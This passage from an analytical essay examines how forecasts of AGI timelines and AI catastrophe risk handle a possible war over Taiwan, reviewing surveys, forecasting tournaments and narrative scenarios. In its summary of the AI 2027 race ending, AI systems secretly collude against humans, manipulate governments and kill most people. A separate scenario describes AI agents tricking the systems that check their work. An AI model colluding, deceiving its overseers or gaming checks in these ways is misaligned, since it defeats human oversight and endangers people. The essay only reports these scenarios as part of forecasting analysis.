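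Sanders himself expected AGI to speed up the remaining steps. He thought AGI by 2043 was far more likely than transformative AGI by 2043, and his quick guess for transformative AGI by 2053 was 3%, more than seven times the figure for 2043. He suggested to the paper's most persistent critic that they probably disagreed most about how fast AI would improve itself. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic is evidence for the critic's view.

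The war factor has to change too. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise readers who think AGI is likely within five to ten years to cut the odds of derailment substantially, because there is less time for anything to go wrong. The size of the cut can be roughly estimated from their own numbers. A 40% chance of severe war by 2042, spread evenly over the years, is a hazard rate of about 2.5% a year, or 12% over five years. If such a war still had a 75% chance of pushing AGI past the deadline, the chance of derailment by war would be 9%, and the war factor would rise from 70% to 91%.

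A milder war factor can lower a forecast by more percentage points than a harsher one if the peacetime probability is higher. Suppose, with an invented number, that a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within five years if nothing derails it. A war factor of 91% lowers that by 4.5 percentage points. In the 2023 paper, the harsher factor of 70% lowered the forecast by less than 0.2 points because the probability was already so small. Faster AI progress makes a war less likely to come in time to derail AGI, but it also raises the peacetime probability that a war would reduce.

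### McGuire's estimate of catastrophic risk

War could affect how dangerous AI is as well as when it arrives. In *Formosa*, which Lily Ottinger edited, Joel McGuire estimates that an invasion of Taiwan would add about 1.5 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's people by 2100. McGuire, who forecasts conflicts as a hobby, attributes 0.9 points of that increase to nuclear war and 0.6 to AI and biological risks together.

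The nuclear part multiplies three numbers:

37% (invasion within ten years) × 50% (the United States intervenes) × 5% (the war turns nuclear) = 0.9%

The 37% comes from about 800 people on the forecasting site Metaculus; McGuire's own estimate is 25%. The site's forecast for American intervention was 62%, which he lowered to 50% because he considered the Trump administration less willing to defend other countries. The result would be 1.1% with the site's figures for both and 0.6% with his own.

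The 5% is his own guess. He thinks fear of retaliation would restrain both governments, and that they could probably keep most of the fighting away from each other's territory. His main worry is an accident. For example, American forces might destroy Chinese nuclear missiles while attacking anti-ship missiles, and each side might then expect the other to launch a nuclear attack first.

For AI and biological risks, McGuire starts from a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100, with 7 points from AI and 3 from biology. These are rough averages of what subject experts and successful forecasters believed in 2023. The rest of the calculation uses numbers that he openly calls made up:

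10% × 40% × 75% × 65% × 33% = 0.64%

He assumes that people could eliminate 40% of the risk, that 75% of this reduction would require international coordination, and that 65% of the coordinated part depends on the United States and China working together. Cooperation between the two countries could therefore prevent about 2 percentage points of risk. He gets the 33% by supposing that an invasion would stop this cooperation for 25 of the 75 years to 2100, which would bring back a third of the preventable risk.

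McGuire's weakest step is adding the two results. The nuclear figure includes the 37% chance of an invasion, but the AI and biological figure doesn't, because the 33% describes what follows once an invasion has taken place.

There are two ways to correct this, depending on the question. If an invasion happens, it adds 2.5 points of risk from nuclear war and 0.64 from AI and biology, or about 3.1 in total. To measure what the possibility of an invasion adds to the century's risk, both figures have to be multiplied by 37%, which reduces the AI and biology figure to 0.24 and makes the total about 1.2 points. McGuire and Ottinger say that the invasion accounts for 8% of all catastrophic risk by the experts' estimates and 17% by the forecasters'. With the total corrected to 1.2 points, those shares become about 6% and 13%.

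AI accounts for only a small part of this. McGuire applies the same fractions to both risks, and AI makes up 7 of the original 10 points, so it accounts for about 0.17 of the corrected 0.24 percentage points.

The 33% also depends on the danger from AI being spread evenly over the rest of the century, because McGuire calculates it from an average of 25 lost years of cooperation out of 75. If the danger instead falls in the next ten years, an invasion at the start of that period could stop cooperation throughout it, and all of the preventable risk would return rather than a third. An invasion after that period would make almost no difference.

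Several readers objected that the estimate leaves out chips, and one thought the effect of chips on AI timelines would probably outweigh everything the estimate includes. They disagreed about whether this effect would make AI development safer or more dangerous. Destroyed fabs might delay advanced AI by a couple of years and give safety researchers more time. But if China came out of the war with a larger share of the world's best chips, the race between the two countries could become closer and more dangerous. One reader was also unsure whether an invasion would make an agreement on AI less likely, as McGuire assumes, or more likely.

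McGuire suggests in a footnote that a hard-fought invasion might set back China's chip industry by a decade and give Western companies time to develop AGI safely. His AI figure of 1.5 points leaves this out and counts only the loss of cooperation. It is uncertain whether a war would raise or lower the risk from AI overall.

### How an average hides a war

A forecaster who gives war its own branch can still obscure it by publishing a single number. The example below uses invented figures for the compute available in 2030, where 100 is the amount under steady growth. It compares a forecaster who gives war a 5% chance with one who gives it 25% and reduces the probabilities of the other branches in proportion.

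| | Compute in 2030 | Weight if war is unlikely | Weight if war is more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 100 | 55% | 43% |
| Investment boom | 400 | 20% | 16% |
| Investment slump | 20 | 20% | 16% |
| War over Taiwan | 5 | 5% | 25% |
| **Mean** | | **139** | **111** |
| **Median** | | **100** | **100** |
| **10th percentile** | | **20** | **5** |

The second forecaster puts the chance of war at 25%, compared with the first's 5%, and a war would leave the world with a twentieth of the compute that steady growth would bring. Yet mean compute falls by only about a fifth. Most of the original mean comes from the boom, which contributes 80 of the 139 units, while the war branch contributes 0.25 units. Raising the chance of war to 25% reduces the combined probability of the other branches from 95% to 75%, so the mean could not fall by much more than a fifth even if a war destroyed every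 chip in the world.

The two medians are the same. The forecasters' disagreement appears only at the low end of the distribution, where the 10th percentile drops from 20 to 5.

This becomes a problem when someone uses the compute forecast to predict when AI will reach a given level. Suppose that level requires 50 units. A timeline model that takes the mean as its input will predict that developers have enough by 2030 in both cases, since 139 and 111 are well above 50. But they have enough only in the steady and boom branches, whose combined weight falls from 75% to 59%. To capture that drop, the forecaster has to run the timeline model separately in each branch and average the resulting probabilities, rather than averaging the compute.

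## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

In surveys and forecasting tournaments, people directly estimate the dates and quantities that models calculate. They can account for the risk of a war over Taiwan without modeling it separately. Whether the published estimate reflects that risk depends on the question, and some organizers tell respondents to leave disruptions out.

### The AI Impacts surveys

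In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. It asked when high-level machine intelligence would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption." The combined forecast from 1,714 answers was a 10% chance of feasibility by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

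The 2047 date is therefore a conditional forecast, although respondents had to decide what the condition covered. A war between the United States and China would surely count as a major disruption to science. Whether a blockade of Taiwan would count is less clear, because it could cut off the supply of AI chips while most of the world's laboratories kept working. The AI Futures Project's April 2025 condition, which ruled out significant supply chain disruptions, covers a blockade much more clearly.

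The survey's 2047 date can be compared with a forecast that includes war only after adding the possibility of war. The survey's figures show roughly how much this would change. The chance of high-level machine intelligence rises by 40 percentage points between 2027 and 2047, or about 2 points a year, so a war that delayed it by five years would lower the chance by 2047 by about 10 points. At the invented rate of 4% a year from earlier sections, the chance of a war by 2047 is about 62%. The overall chance of high-level machine intelligence by then would fall from 50% to about 44%, and the 50% date would move to about 2050. This overstates the effect, since a war in the 2040s would not have time to cause the full delay by 2047. But the survey's condition also excludes other disruptions, such as a severe pandemic, and a full conversion would have to add those too.

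A shift of three years is small beside the survey's other uncertainties. AI Impacts' 2022 survey put the 50% date at 2060, thirteen years later than the 2023 survey's 2047. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date for all occupations becoming fully automatable, which sounds like nearly the same milestone, was 2116. The results also predate the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, so 2047 is a poor guide to what AI researchers would say now.

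### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts on threats to humanity and 80 superforecasters, people who had been exceptionally accurate in earlier tournaments. They worked in teams, exchanged arguments in writing, and summarized their reasons for each forecast.

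Some of the questions matched inputs to Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with the median forecasts of the 31 or 32 superforecasters who answered each question.

| Input or result | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Compute cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
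| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2050, later revised to 2040 | About 2090, using their inputs in Cotra's model |

Hadshar quotes seven teams explaining their price forecasts, and two of them mention Taiwan. One wrote that war, "especially over Taiwan," could raise prices or slow progress. The other thought that the United States might need decades to bring chipmaking home, and that tensions over Taiwan could therefore disrupt the fall in costs. The question asked only for the lowest price of a fixed amount of computing power, so these teams raised Taiwan unprompted. They may have been more likely to do so than most AI researchers, because they were also forecasting nuclear war and other catastrophes in the same tournament.

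Neither quotation includes a probability of war or an estimate of its effect on prices. A third team put the chance of a catastrophe at around 5% and reasoned that "only the 95th percentile forecasts should be affected by this consideration." Participants gave five percentiles for each quantity, and Hadshar's date of about 2090 uses the middle one, which a 5% risk of very high prices hardly changes. She uses the high end of the price forecasts only in her most conservative calculation, which gives a date after 2100. That calculation also assumes low spending and slow improvement in algorithms, so nobody can isolate an effect of war.

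The question was also badly suited to measuring a shortage because participants had to forecast a chip's retail price at release. If a blockade stopped new chips from coming out and buyers bid up the old ones, the old chips' release prices would stay the same. The official answer might then hardly change even if a developer with plenty of money could find nothing to buy.

None of the reasons Hadshar quotes on spending mentions Taiwan. One team suggested that competition between the United States and China could lead to a huge public AI project, which would raise spending. The same rivalry could also make a war more likely and so raise the price of chips. A model that takes the median answer to each question separately leaves out this link between spending and chip prices.

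The superforecasters' final AI forecasts take into account everything they considered relevant, but there is no way to tell how much the risk of war affected them. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the Institute asked them directly at the end of the tournament, their median answer was 3.75%. Fear of war could explain some of the difference, but Hadshar thinks most participants would have rejected the model's assumptions, which could explain far more.

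The answers were also too inconsistent to reveal a small discount for war. The Institute defined transformative AI as growth of more than 15% in world output in a single year. The superforecasters' median probability of such growth by 2100 was 3%, lower than their figure for 2070, although the period to 2100 includes the period to 2070. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data for the price question. Many of them had predicted prices worse than those already available.

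The tournament's results so far do little to test the allowance for war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known outcomes and finds that individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Superforecasters had given the results that AI achieved on four tests an average probability of only 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. The Institute attributes the rule's success partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that leaves out war will perform well as long as there is peace, so its success is not a reason to exclude war from forecasts.

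### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that began in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, whom the Institute compares with superforecasters and the general public.

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked experts and superforecasters for the probability that more than half of its panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as human labor. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median probability of 80% for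 both groups. The median date, if it happens, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

This definition has no exception for war, so panelists could factor the risk of one into their forecasts. A war could delay AGI under this definition even after developers had built a capable enough system. Scarce chips might push the system's running costs above the limit, or a government might reserve it for military use and keep it off the market.

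LEAP's 2050 date and AI Impacts' 2047 date rest on different conditions. AI Impacts' respondents assumed no major disruption, while LEAP's date covers only futures in which AGI arrives before 2100. The median LEAP expert put the chance of such a future at 80%, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is half of that, or about 40%. The overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. A panelist who expected war to delay AGI by a few years would give a later date, while one who expected war to prevent it for the rest of the century would give a lower chance of arrival before 2100.

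The same survey asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. If panelists answered in their own words, their answers could show how many think of Taiwan unprompted, but the Institute's highlights do not include the replies. The Institute has also run a survey on security and geopolitics. These panelists' odds of a war over Taiwan would be useful because the same people also forecast when AGI will arrive, but the odds alone would not show how much each person had changed their AGI date to account for the risk of war.

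Chip supply bears more directly on LEAP's forecast for data centers. In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected the worldwide capacity of hyperscale data centers (those of at least 100 megawatts) to reach 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That is growth of about 17% a year. Europe 2031 projects about 370 gigawatts for AI alone by 2031.

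The Institute's account of the panelists' reasons does not mention Taiwan or a chip shortage, though fear of losing Taiwan's chips could in principle explain part of this gap. Some panelists attributed the current building boom to a financial bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring companies much more revenue. The panel has also underestimated AI for reasons unrelated to war. In 2025 its median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by 2030. Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that models had reached 94% by September 2026.

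The 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles that LEAP panelists give for many quantities can also obscure the risk of war that a panelist has in mind. If a panelist gives war a 20% chance and expects it to leave data center capacity below every peaceful outcome, all the war outcomes fall below the 25th percentile, the lowest one the panelist reports. The median does fall, to what would have been the 37.5th percentile without war, but a panelist who merely expected slower growth could give the same answer.

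In 2025 the average LEAP expert gave a 28% chance that AI in 2030 would best match a "slow" scenario, with abilities close to those of 2025. A war that halted AI progress would be one way to reach that scenario, so the average expert gave such a war at most a 28% chance. The implied chance is presumably much lower, because technical obstacles or a lack of investment could also lead to the slow scenario.

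### Asking about war and AI together

Other panels ask about war more directly. In December 2025, the consensus forecast in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was a 1% chance that China's military would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island within six months, or about 2% a year if the risk stayed constant. The question does not cover what would happen to AI. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* surveys strategists about both geopolitics and technology over the coming decade, but asking about both in one survey does not show how a respondent's view of one affects their view of the other.

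Conditional questions would show how long experts expect a conflict over Taiwan to delay AGI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel already answers such questions about other risks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's estimates of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people. The median expert gave 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. The Institute could ask the same people when they expect AGI if China blockades Taiwan in 2028, and when they expect it if no conflict occurs. The difference between the two dates would be each panelist's estimate of the delay.

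It could also ask how likely a blockade is under slow and under rapid AI progress, which would quantify the link that Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe. A blockade in 2027 could itself slow AI progress, so panelists might associate slow progress with war even if they believed that rapid progress provokes it. Asking about progress up to the end of 2027 and a blockade that begins later would largely avoid this problem.

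## Taiwan in narrative AI scenarios

A narrative scenario describes the future as a dated story. Its writers must choose whether China has attacked Taiwan by a given month, whereas people answering a survey can give a range. A single story can describe who might start a war, why, and what would happen to AI afterward, but not how probable the war is.

The best-known example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, as AI systems take over more and more of AI research. The main story runs to October 2027, when a committee of officials and company leaders must decide whether to keep using an AI that may be working against its makers. The story then splits into a race ending, in which the committee keeps using the AI, and a slowdown ending, in which it stops to look for a safer design.

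### The Taiwan passages of AI 2027

Taiwan first comes up as a target in mid-2026. China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. China's leader decides to take the race seriously and begins to bring the country's AI research under state control. Other Party members discuss "extreme measures" against the West's chip advantage, including a blockade or full invasion of Taiwan. Meanwhile, China's intelligence agencies are planning to steal OpenBrain's AI.

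In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal the weights of the leading American AI model in February 2027. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, China's leading AI company. The attacks do little damage because China has cut its main AI site off from outside networks. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious. *AI 2027* covers these military moves in half a sentence before returning to AI research.

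By August 2027, China has 10% of the world's compute and American companies have 70%. AI is speeding up research tenfold in China and 25-fold in the United States, and new export controls will probably widen the gap. Chinese doves want to try another theft, while hawks want action against Taiwan because TSMC still supplies more than 80% of American AI chips. China also sounds out American diplomats about an arms control treaty, without success.

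AI 2027 includes no attack on Taiwan in its main story or in either of its two endings. In the race ending, China's leader realizes by November 2027 that American AI could bring down his government. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, but the United States refuses because it is winning. In 2028 the two countries' most advanced AI systems secretly agree to support each other against the humans. They talk both governments into an arms race and then, in 2029, into a peace deal. The AI that results from the deal kills almost everyone in 2030.

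China comes closer to war in the slowdown ending. The president gives OpenBrain most of the computing power of its American competitors, which leaves it with five times as much as DeepCent. In December 2027, China wants both sides to slow down and considers going to war if the United States won't agree. According to the narration, China was "prepping to invade Taiwan anyway." Diplomats discuss several options, including war and a joint research project, but the governments choose none of them.

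Two months later, OpenBrain's AI warns the president that racing ahead could provoke a war, possibly a nuclear one, and that China is already making vague threats. The president races ahead anyway, reasoning that China may not fight and that the two sides could probably reach a deal before a war turned nuclear. The two countries sign a treaty in July 2028.

Enforcing that treaty requires working chip factories, which switch to making chips that can run only approved AI. Both countries replace their old chips with these over several months. If a war had wrecked TSMC's factories, the replacement would have taken far longer, unless the story's AI-run industry could rebuild them quickly. The more hopeful ending therefore depends on peace in Taiwan for its safety measures as well as its computing power.

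*AI 2027* treats a Taiwan crisis as possibly separate from AI in only two places. One is the remark that China was preparing to invade anyway. The other is a footnote to February 2027, when AI becomes the American government's second priority. According to the footnote, the top priority is whichever crisis is most pressing, such as "an arms buildup around Taiwan," fresh fighting in the Middle East or political turmoil at home. A new war in the Middle East did begin in 2026, so these were sensible examples. But the footnote only explains why officials are busy, and the plot doesn't depend on which crisis it is.

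### Why China holds back

AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, gives China a strong motive to attack Taiwan but doesn't explain why it never does. Until early 2027, one possible reason is that stealing an AI is easier than invading Taiwan. After that, China may be hoping for a treaty. But by November 2027 in the race ending, the United States has rejected the treaty and China's leader fears for his government, so that hope no longer explains China's restraint. In the slowdown ending, the two sides can't agree on a treaty because neither wants to be seen giving in or trusts the other to keep its word, but this hardly explains why China stays at peace.

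Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the story, argues in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) that a country about to come second in the race to superintelligence has a strong incentive to stop the other from winning. If the United States were on course to win by three months, China might have to choose between accepting defeat and doing "something dramatic," such as attacking American data centers. At best, he thinks, the danger would push both sides toward an agreement, but he leaves readers to decide how likely that is.

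Alexander's choice of target fits the numbers in the story. If China had blockaded Taiwan in August 2027, American companies would still have had seven times as much installed computing power as China. In the race ending, superintelligence (an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) arrives four months later. To catch up in that time, China would have had to destroy chips that were already in use.

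An attack a year earlier would have had much more effect, because in the story's compute forecast, most of the world's compute at the end of 2027 comes from chips made that year. But in mid-2026, China's leaders are only beginning to believe that AGI is near. By the time they understand what is at stake, closing TSMC's fabs would no longer help them much. This is a fairly good reason for China's restraint in late 2027, though it doesn't appear in the story.

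China would also lose chips. According to another footnote, it adds computing power equal to about 1.5 million H100s in the year to mid-2026: about 800,000 from chips made by the Chinese company Huawei, 450,000 from smuggled Nvidia chips, and 250,000 from legal imports. A blockade would cut off most or all of the smuggled and legally imported chips, which make up nearly half the total. The United States would lose a larger share of its supply, so China would still gain ground despite its own large loss. The doubts that Powers-Riggs and Bresnick raise about China's army and economy would also favor restraint, but the story mentions neither.

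The story gives no reason for China's restraint, so readers can't tell how confident the authors are that China would hold back. It mentions an attack as an option for China at least three times, in mid-2026, August 2027 and, in the slowdown ending, December 2027. If China had a 20% chance of attacking each time (an invented number), a writer who always picked the most likely next event would have China hold back all three times, even though the chance of that happening would be only 51%.

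### The tabletop exercises

*AI 2027* reports that about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed its story. The AI Futures Project's description of the games mentions that players sometimes invaded Taiwan. The scenario doesn't report how many games included an invasion, when it came, or how it affected the players' supply of chips. In a comment on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, one reader asked the group to publish the rules of the games and wanted its compute forecast to allow for China catching up with the United States by cutting off the US supply of Taiwanese chips.

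A count of invasions would be useful, but it would not give a probability of war. If, hypothetically, players had invaded in 3 of 25 games, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would be about 3% to 31%. Even a precise rate would come from a game about AI, in which players have little reason to start a war over Taiwan's political status.

The starting date matters too. One later game began only about nine months before superintelligence. China's leaders in the game considered both an AI catastrophe and American dominance unacceptable, but they had little time to act and nothing to offer an American side that refused to slow down. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, thought afterward that China could have played more boldly. Games that start this late can't include a war that breaks out years earlier, when the loss of new chips would matter most.

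In the same game, non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centers that held much of the world's compute, which made Taiwan more important. For example, if the world has 100 units of compute and Taiwan adds 5 a month, a month's output is 5% of the stock. If missiles destroy 80 units, that output is 25% of what remains. So the argument that Taiwan matters little by late 2027 holds only while the data centers are safe. If China chose the kind of attack Alexander suggests, control of Taiwan's fabs would help determine who could rebuild first.

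Security policy analysts sometimes start with a Taiwan crisis rather than an AI race. *Red Kraken*, an exercise run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, opens in summer 2027 with the crisis already under way. The Chinese military is holding drills so large that they effectively quarantine the island, and American intelligence has detected preparations for cyberattacks. Members of two House of Representatives committees played the American government, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. AI is a weapon in this crisis, but the exercise doesn't rely on an AI race to explain how the crisis began.

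### Scenarios in which a conflict happens

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* links to a scenario, apparently *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (Dean, 2025), in which China does not blockade Taiwan until 2034, after American cyberattacks on Chinese AI development. Romeo Dean, who also wrote the compute forecast for AI 2027, drafted the story over three Sundays. He calls it his mainline scenario but says it is not well researched.

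In Dean's story, AI companies develop a superhuman coder in 2032, and the story then branches on how quickly AI improves. In the fast branch, an American company invents a much more efficient kind of algorithm and reaches superintelligence within a few months. In the slow branch, superintelligence is still about 18 months away, and China takes a slight lead because it makes more chips and robots. The United States responds with heavy sabotage, and the two sides sabotage each other for about a year until the conflict becomes a war fought mainly with drones and robots. China wins because its industry grows faster, and it reaches superintelligence before the war can turn nuclear.

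In Dean's scenario, China is in a very different position than in AI 2027. The Chinese government triples its spending on the chip industry in 2026, to about $120 billion a year. By late 2027, China can mass-produce the machines needed to make the kind of chips American companies were using in 2020. Between 2030 and 2032, it masters extreme ultraviolet lithography, which the most advanced chips require. By 2034, it could close off Taiwan and still supply its own AI companies with chips, which it could not have done in 2026.

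This makes a late blockade more plausible than an early one, though Dean's summary doesn't give it as China's reason for acting. This also makes the story's date depend on a forecast about chipmaking machines. After talking to experts, Dean decided that China would probably take longer than in the story, and he now puts the story's pace at around his 30th percentile. If China still needed Taiwanese chips in 2034, it would have more to lose from a blockade.

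In Dean's scenario, war breaks out in the branch where AI progress is slow. A slower race leaves more time for sabotage to escalate and for China to build the industry it needs to win. In the fast branch, the United States pulls far ahead so quickly that there is hardly time for a war. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick suggest the opposite link, in which China attacks because the United States is about to pull far ahead.

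A forecaster who thinks that AI progress affects the risk of war also has to decide whether a fast or a slow race makes war more likely, because the answer changes the forecast. In the earlier invented example, the overall chance of AI by year T fell from 44% to 41% when the chance of war was 30% in the fast world and 10% in the slow one. Swapping these two figures, as Dean's story suggests, raises the overall chance to 47%.

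In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, China invades Taiwan in late 2026, a year or two earlier than it had planned. American leaders protest but don't want a war, and many no longer care much about Taiwan because trade restrictions have already limited its exports to the United States. The invasion is quick and mostly successful, but TSMC's engineers then destroy their own factory to keep it out of Chinese hands, which ends China's hope of dominating compute in the short term. The world is left without its largest chipmaker until someone can build a plant of similar size.

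In the story, China's plan to invade predates the AI race, but China also hopes to gain computing power. The story also traces the invasion's effects on the chip supply. It simplifies the industry, since TSMC runs many fabs, including one in Arizona that an invasion would not reach. The date also looks wrong, because China had not invaded by early December 2026, but that is weak evidence against the reasoning, which would apply equally to a later year.

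### Scenarios that slow AI in other ways

Some scenarios describe AI progress slowing without a war. *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), includes one called "The Plateau," in which progress slows because developers run short of useful training data and AI agents learn to trick the systems that check their work. American investment stalls, and by 2027 attention has moved to smaller, cheaper models that run on local machines. A long halt in Taiwan's exports could also slow progress, but developers would still know how to improve their systems and would lack the chips to do it.

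The AI Futures Project published a second large scenario, *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A," in July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, and Alexander calls it "a wish list" in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). A recommendation describes what governments ought to do, so it may reasonably assume peace.

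A plan that adds a ten-year delay also adds ten years in which a war could start. At the invented rate of 4% a year used in earlier sections, the chance of a war over Taiwan is about 15% over the four years to 2030 and about 44% over the fourteen years to 2040. Cooperation between the two governments might lower the rate, but the rate would have to fall to about 1.2% a year for the risk over fourteen years to be no higher than the 15% over four.

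Chips would matter throughout that period. One reader of the AI Futures Project plan noted that it holds back research on algorithms, so most of the remaining progress comes from added compute. Someone who worked on the scenario at Lightcone, which designed its website, would rather do the reverse and restrict the supply of compute. He thinks that in many cases this alone could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. A war that shut Taiwan's fabs would crudely restrict compute too, but it would probably also wreck the cooperation between the United States and China that both versions of the plan depend on.

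### Comparing the scenarios

The table compares the stories that give Taiwan a definite role, along with the CSIS exercise.

| Scenario | Conflict | Date | Trigger | Effect on chip supply | Effect on AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race ending | No attack; both sides move forces | February 2027 | Theft of an American AI, then cyberattacks | None | None; superintelligence in December 2027 |
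| AI 2027, slowdown ending | No attack; China considers war | December 2027 | Fear of a permanent American lead, on top of existing preparations | None | None; a deliberate slowdown moves superintelligence to April 2028 |
| *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, slow branch | Blockade and a wider war | Blockade in 2034 | American sabotage of Chinese AI | China outproduces the United States | China reaches superintelligence first; no separate estimate of delay |
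| *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* | Invasion | Late 2026 | An old plan, brought forward | TSMC's engineers destroy its factory | Ends China's hope of quick dominance in compute |
| *Red Kraken* | Quarantine | Summer 2027 | Given at the start | Outside its subject, cyber defense | Outside its subject |

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that AI forecasters usually assume any conflict over Taiwan would be mainly about AI, but that a war could easily begin for other reasons before either government takes AGI seriously. China is building barges for landing troops and practicing landings with civilian ferries. Its army aims to be ready for a conflict over Taiwan by 2027. Xi Jinping, who is in his seventies, may want to take the island in his lifetime, and Chinese leaders may expect slower growth and an aging population to weaken their position later.

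The table mostly supports this claim. In AI 2027, every discussion of attacking Taiwan follows from the race, apart from the word "anyway" and one footnote. In Dean's story, the conflict grows out of sabotage between AI projects. *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* is a partial exception, and the CSIS exercise is a full one, but its purpose is to test cyber defenses and not to say when advanced AI will arrive. The clearest examples of a war that interrupts the AI race from outside are rewrites of AI 2027 by readers, such as *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*

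These few stories are not independent evidence of how forecasters think. Dean helped write AI 2027 before he wrote his own scenario, and Europe 2031 took most of its compute assumptions from the AI Futures Project. CFG had outside experts review its scenarios and sought informal feedback from other projects, including AI 2027. If the AI Futures Project overlooked something about Taiwan, that oversight could have spread to the others.

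The way people write scenarios may also explain the pattern. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote one period, asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, many times. This method is good for finding consequences of AI progress but poor for finding events with other causes, such as an invasion ordered for reasons of history or domestic politics, because those events don't follow from the earlier periods of the scenario.

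None of the stories in the table has a war draw governments' attention to AI, but *Taiwan war timelines* considers this possible. Leaders who had ignored AGI might notice it during the fighting, start secret crash programs and attack each other's fabs and data centers, leaving little room for safety research. The post also suggests that China could use a blockade to bargain for chips, and that the United States might loosen its export controls or give China access to TSMC's technology to end it. World chip supply would then recover and China's share would grow, so a model that treats a blockade only as a loss of compute would miss the main result.

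The argument for considering a war unrelated to AI is weaker now than when it was published. Its author thought it reasonable to ignore such a war when many people expected AI to take off in 2027, but less reasonable once some of the AI 2027 forecasters had moved their medians into the 2030s. The author also said that anyone confident that superintelligence would be well on its way before 2030 should give the argument less weight. The AI Futures Project has since returned to a forecast of 2027, which leaves little time for an unrelated war to come first but does not reduce the risk of a war provoked by the AI race.

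### One path among many

The best defense of these writers is that a story can follow only one path. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe AI 2027 as one of many possible futures, and roughly the one they consider most likely. Adding an invasion would have made the whole story less likely and taught readers less about what happens if AI progress continues without a war. The authors say they considered many other branches, and offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

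This defense works well for an outside war over short periods. At 4% a year, the chance that a war starts between April 2025, when AI 2027 was published, and the end of 2027 is about 11%. A story that aims to be accurate should leave out an event with that probability. Over the eight years from 2026 to 2033, which cover most of the time before the blockade in Dean's story, the chance is about 28%. Peace is still more likely, but a writer who moves forward six months at a time would see only a 2% chance of war at each step and might never notice the total. A note giving the overall probability would correct this without changing the plot.

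The defense is weaker for a war caused by the AI race. AI 2027 gives China's government a reason to fear for its survival, has officials propose an attack, and then drops the subject. An average yearly rate is a poor guide to what a government would do in that position. AI 2027 states that its goal is predictive accuracy, so China's restraint is one of its predictions and needs a reason as much as its predictions about AI do.

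*AI 2027* presents both outcomes of one close decision. The committee that decides OpenBrain's future votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other. The scenario could have treated the August 2027 argument among Chinese officials over Taiwan the same way. A third ending, in which the hawks win, would have had to specify how many chips OpenBrain could still get and whether Agent-3, its most advanced AI at the time, could help build a successor without new ones.

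## Estimates of how long a war would delay AI

Forecasters who treat war as a separate scenario need to estimate when AI would arrive in that scenario, but few people have tried. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites two estimates of the damage to chipmaking: that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and that world chip production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. Both estimates are about the chip industry, so neither can be used directly as the delay to AI.

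### Twenty months or fifteen years

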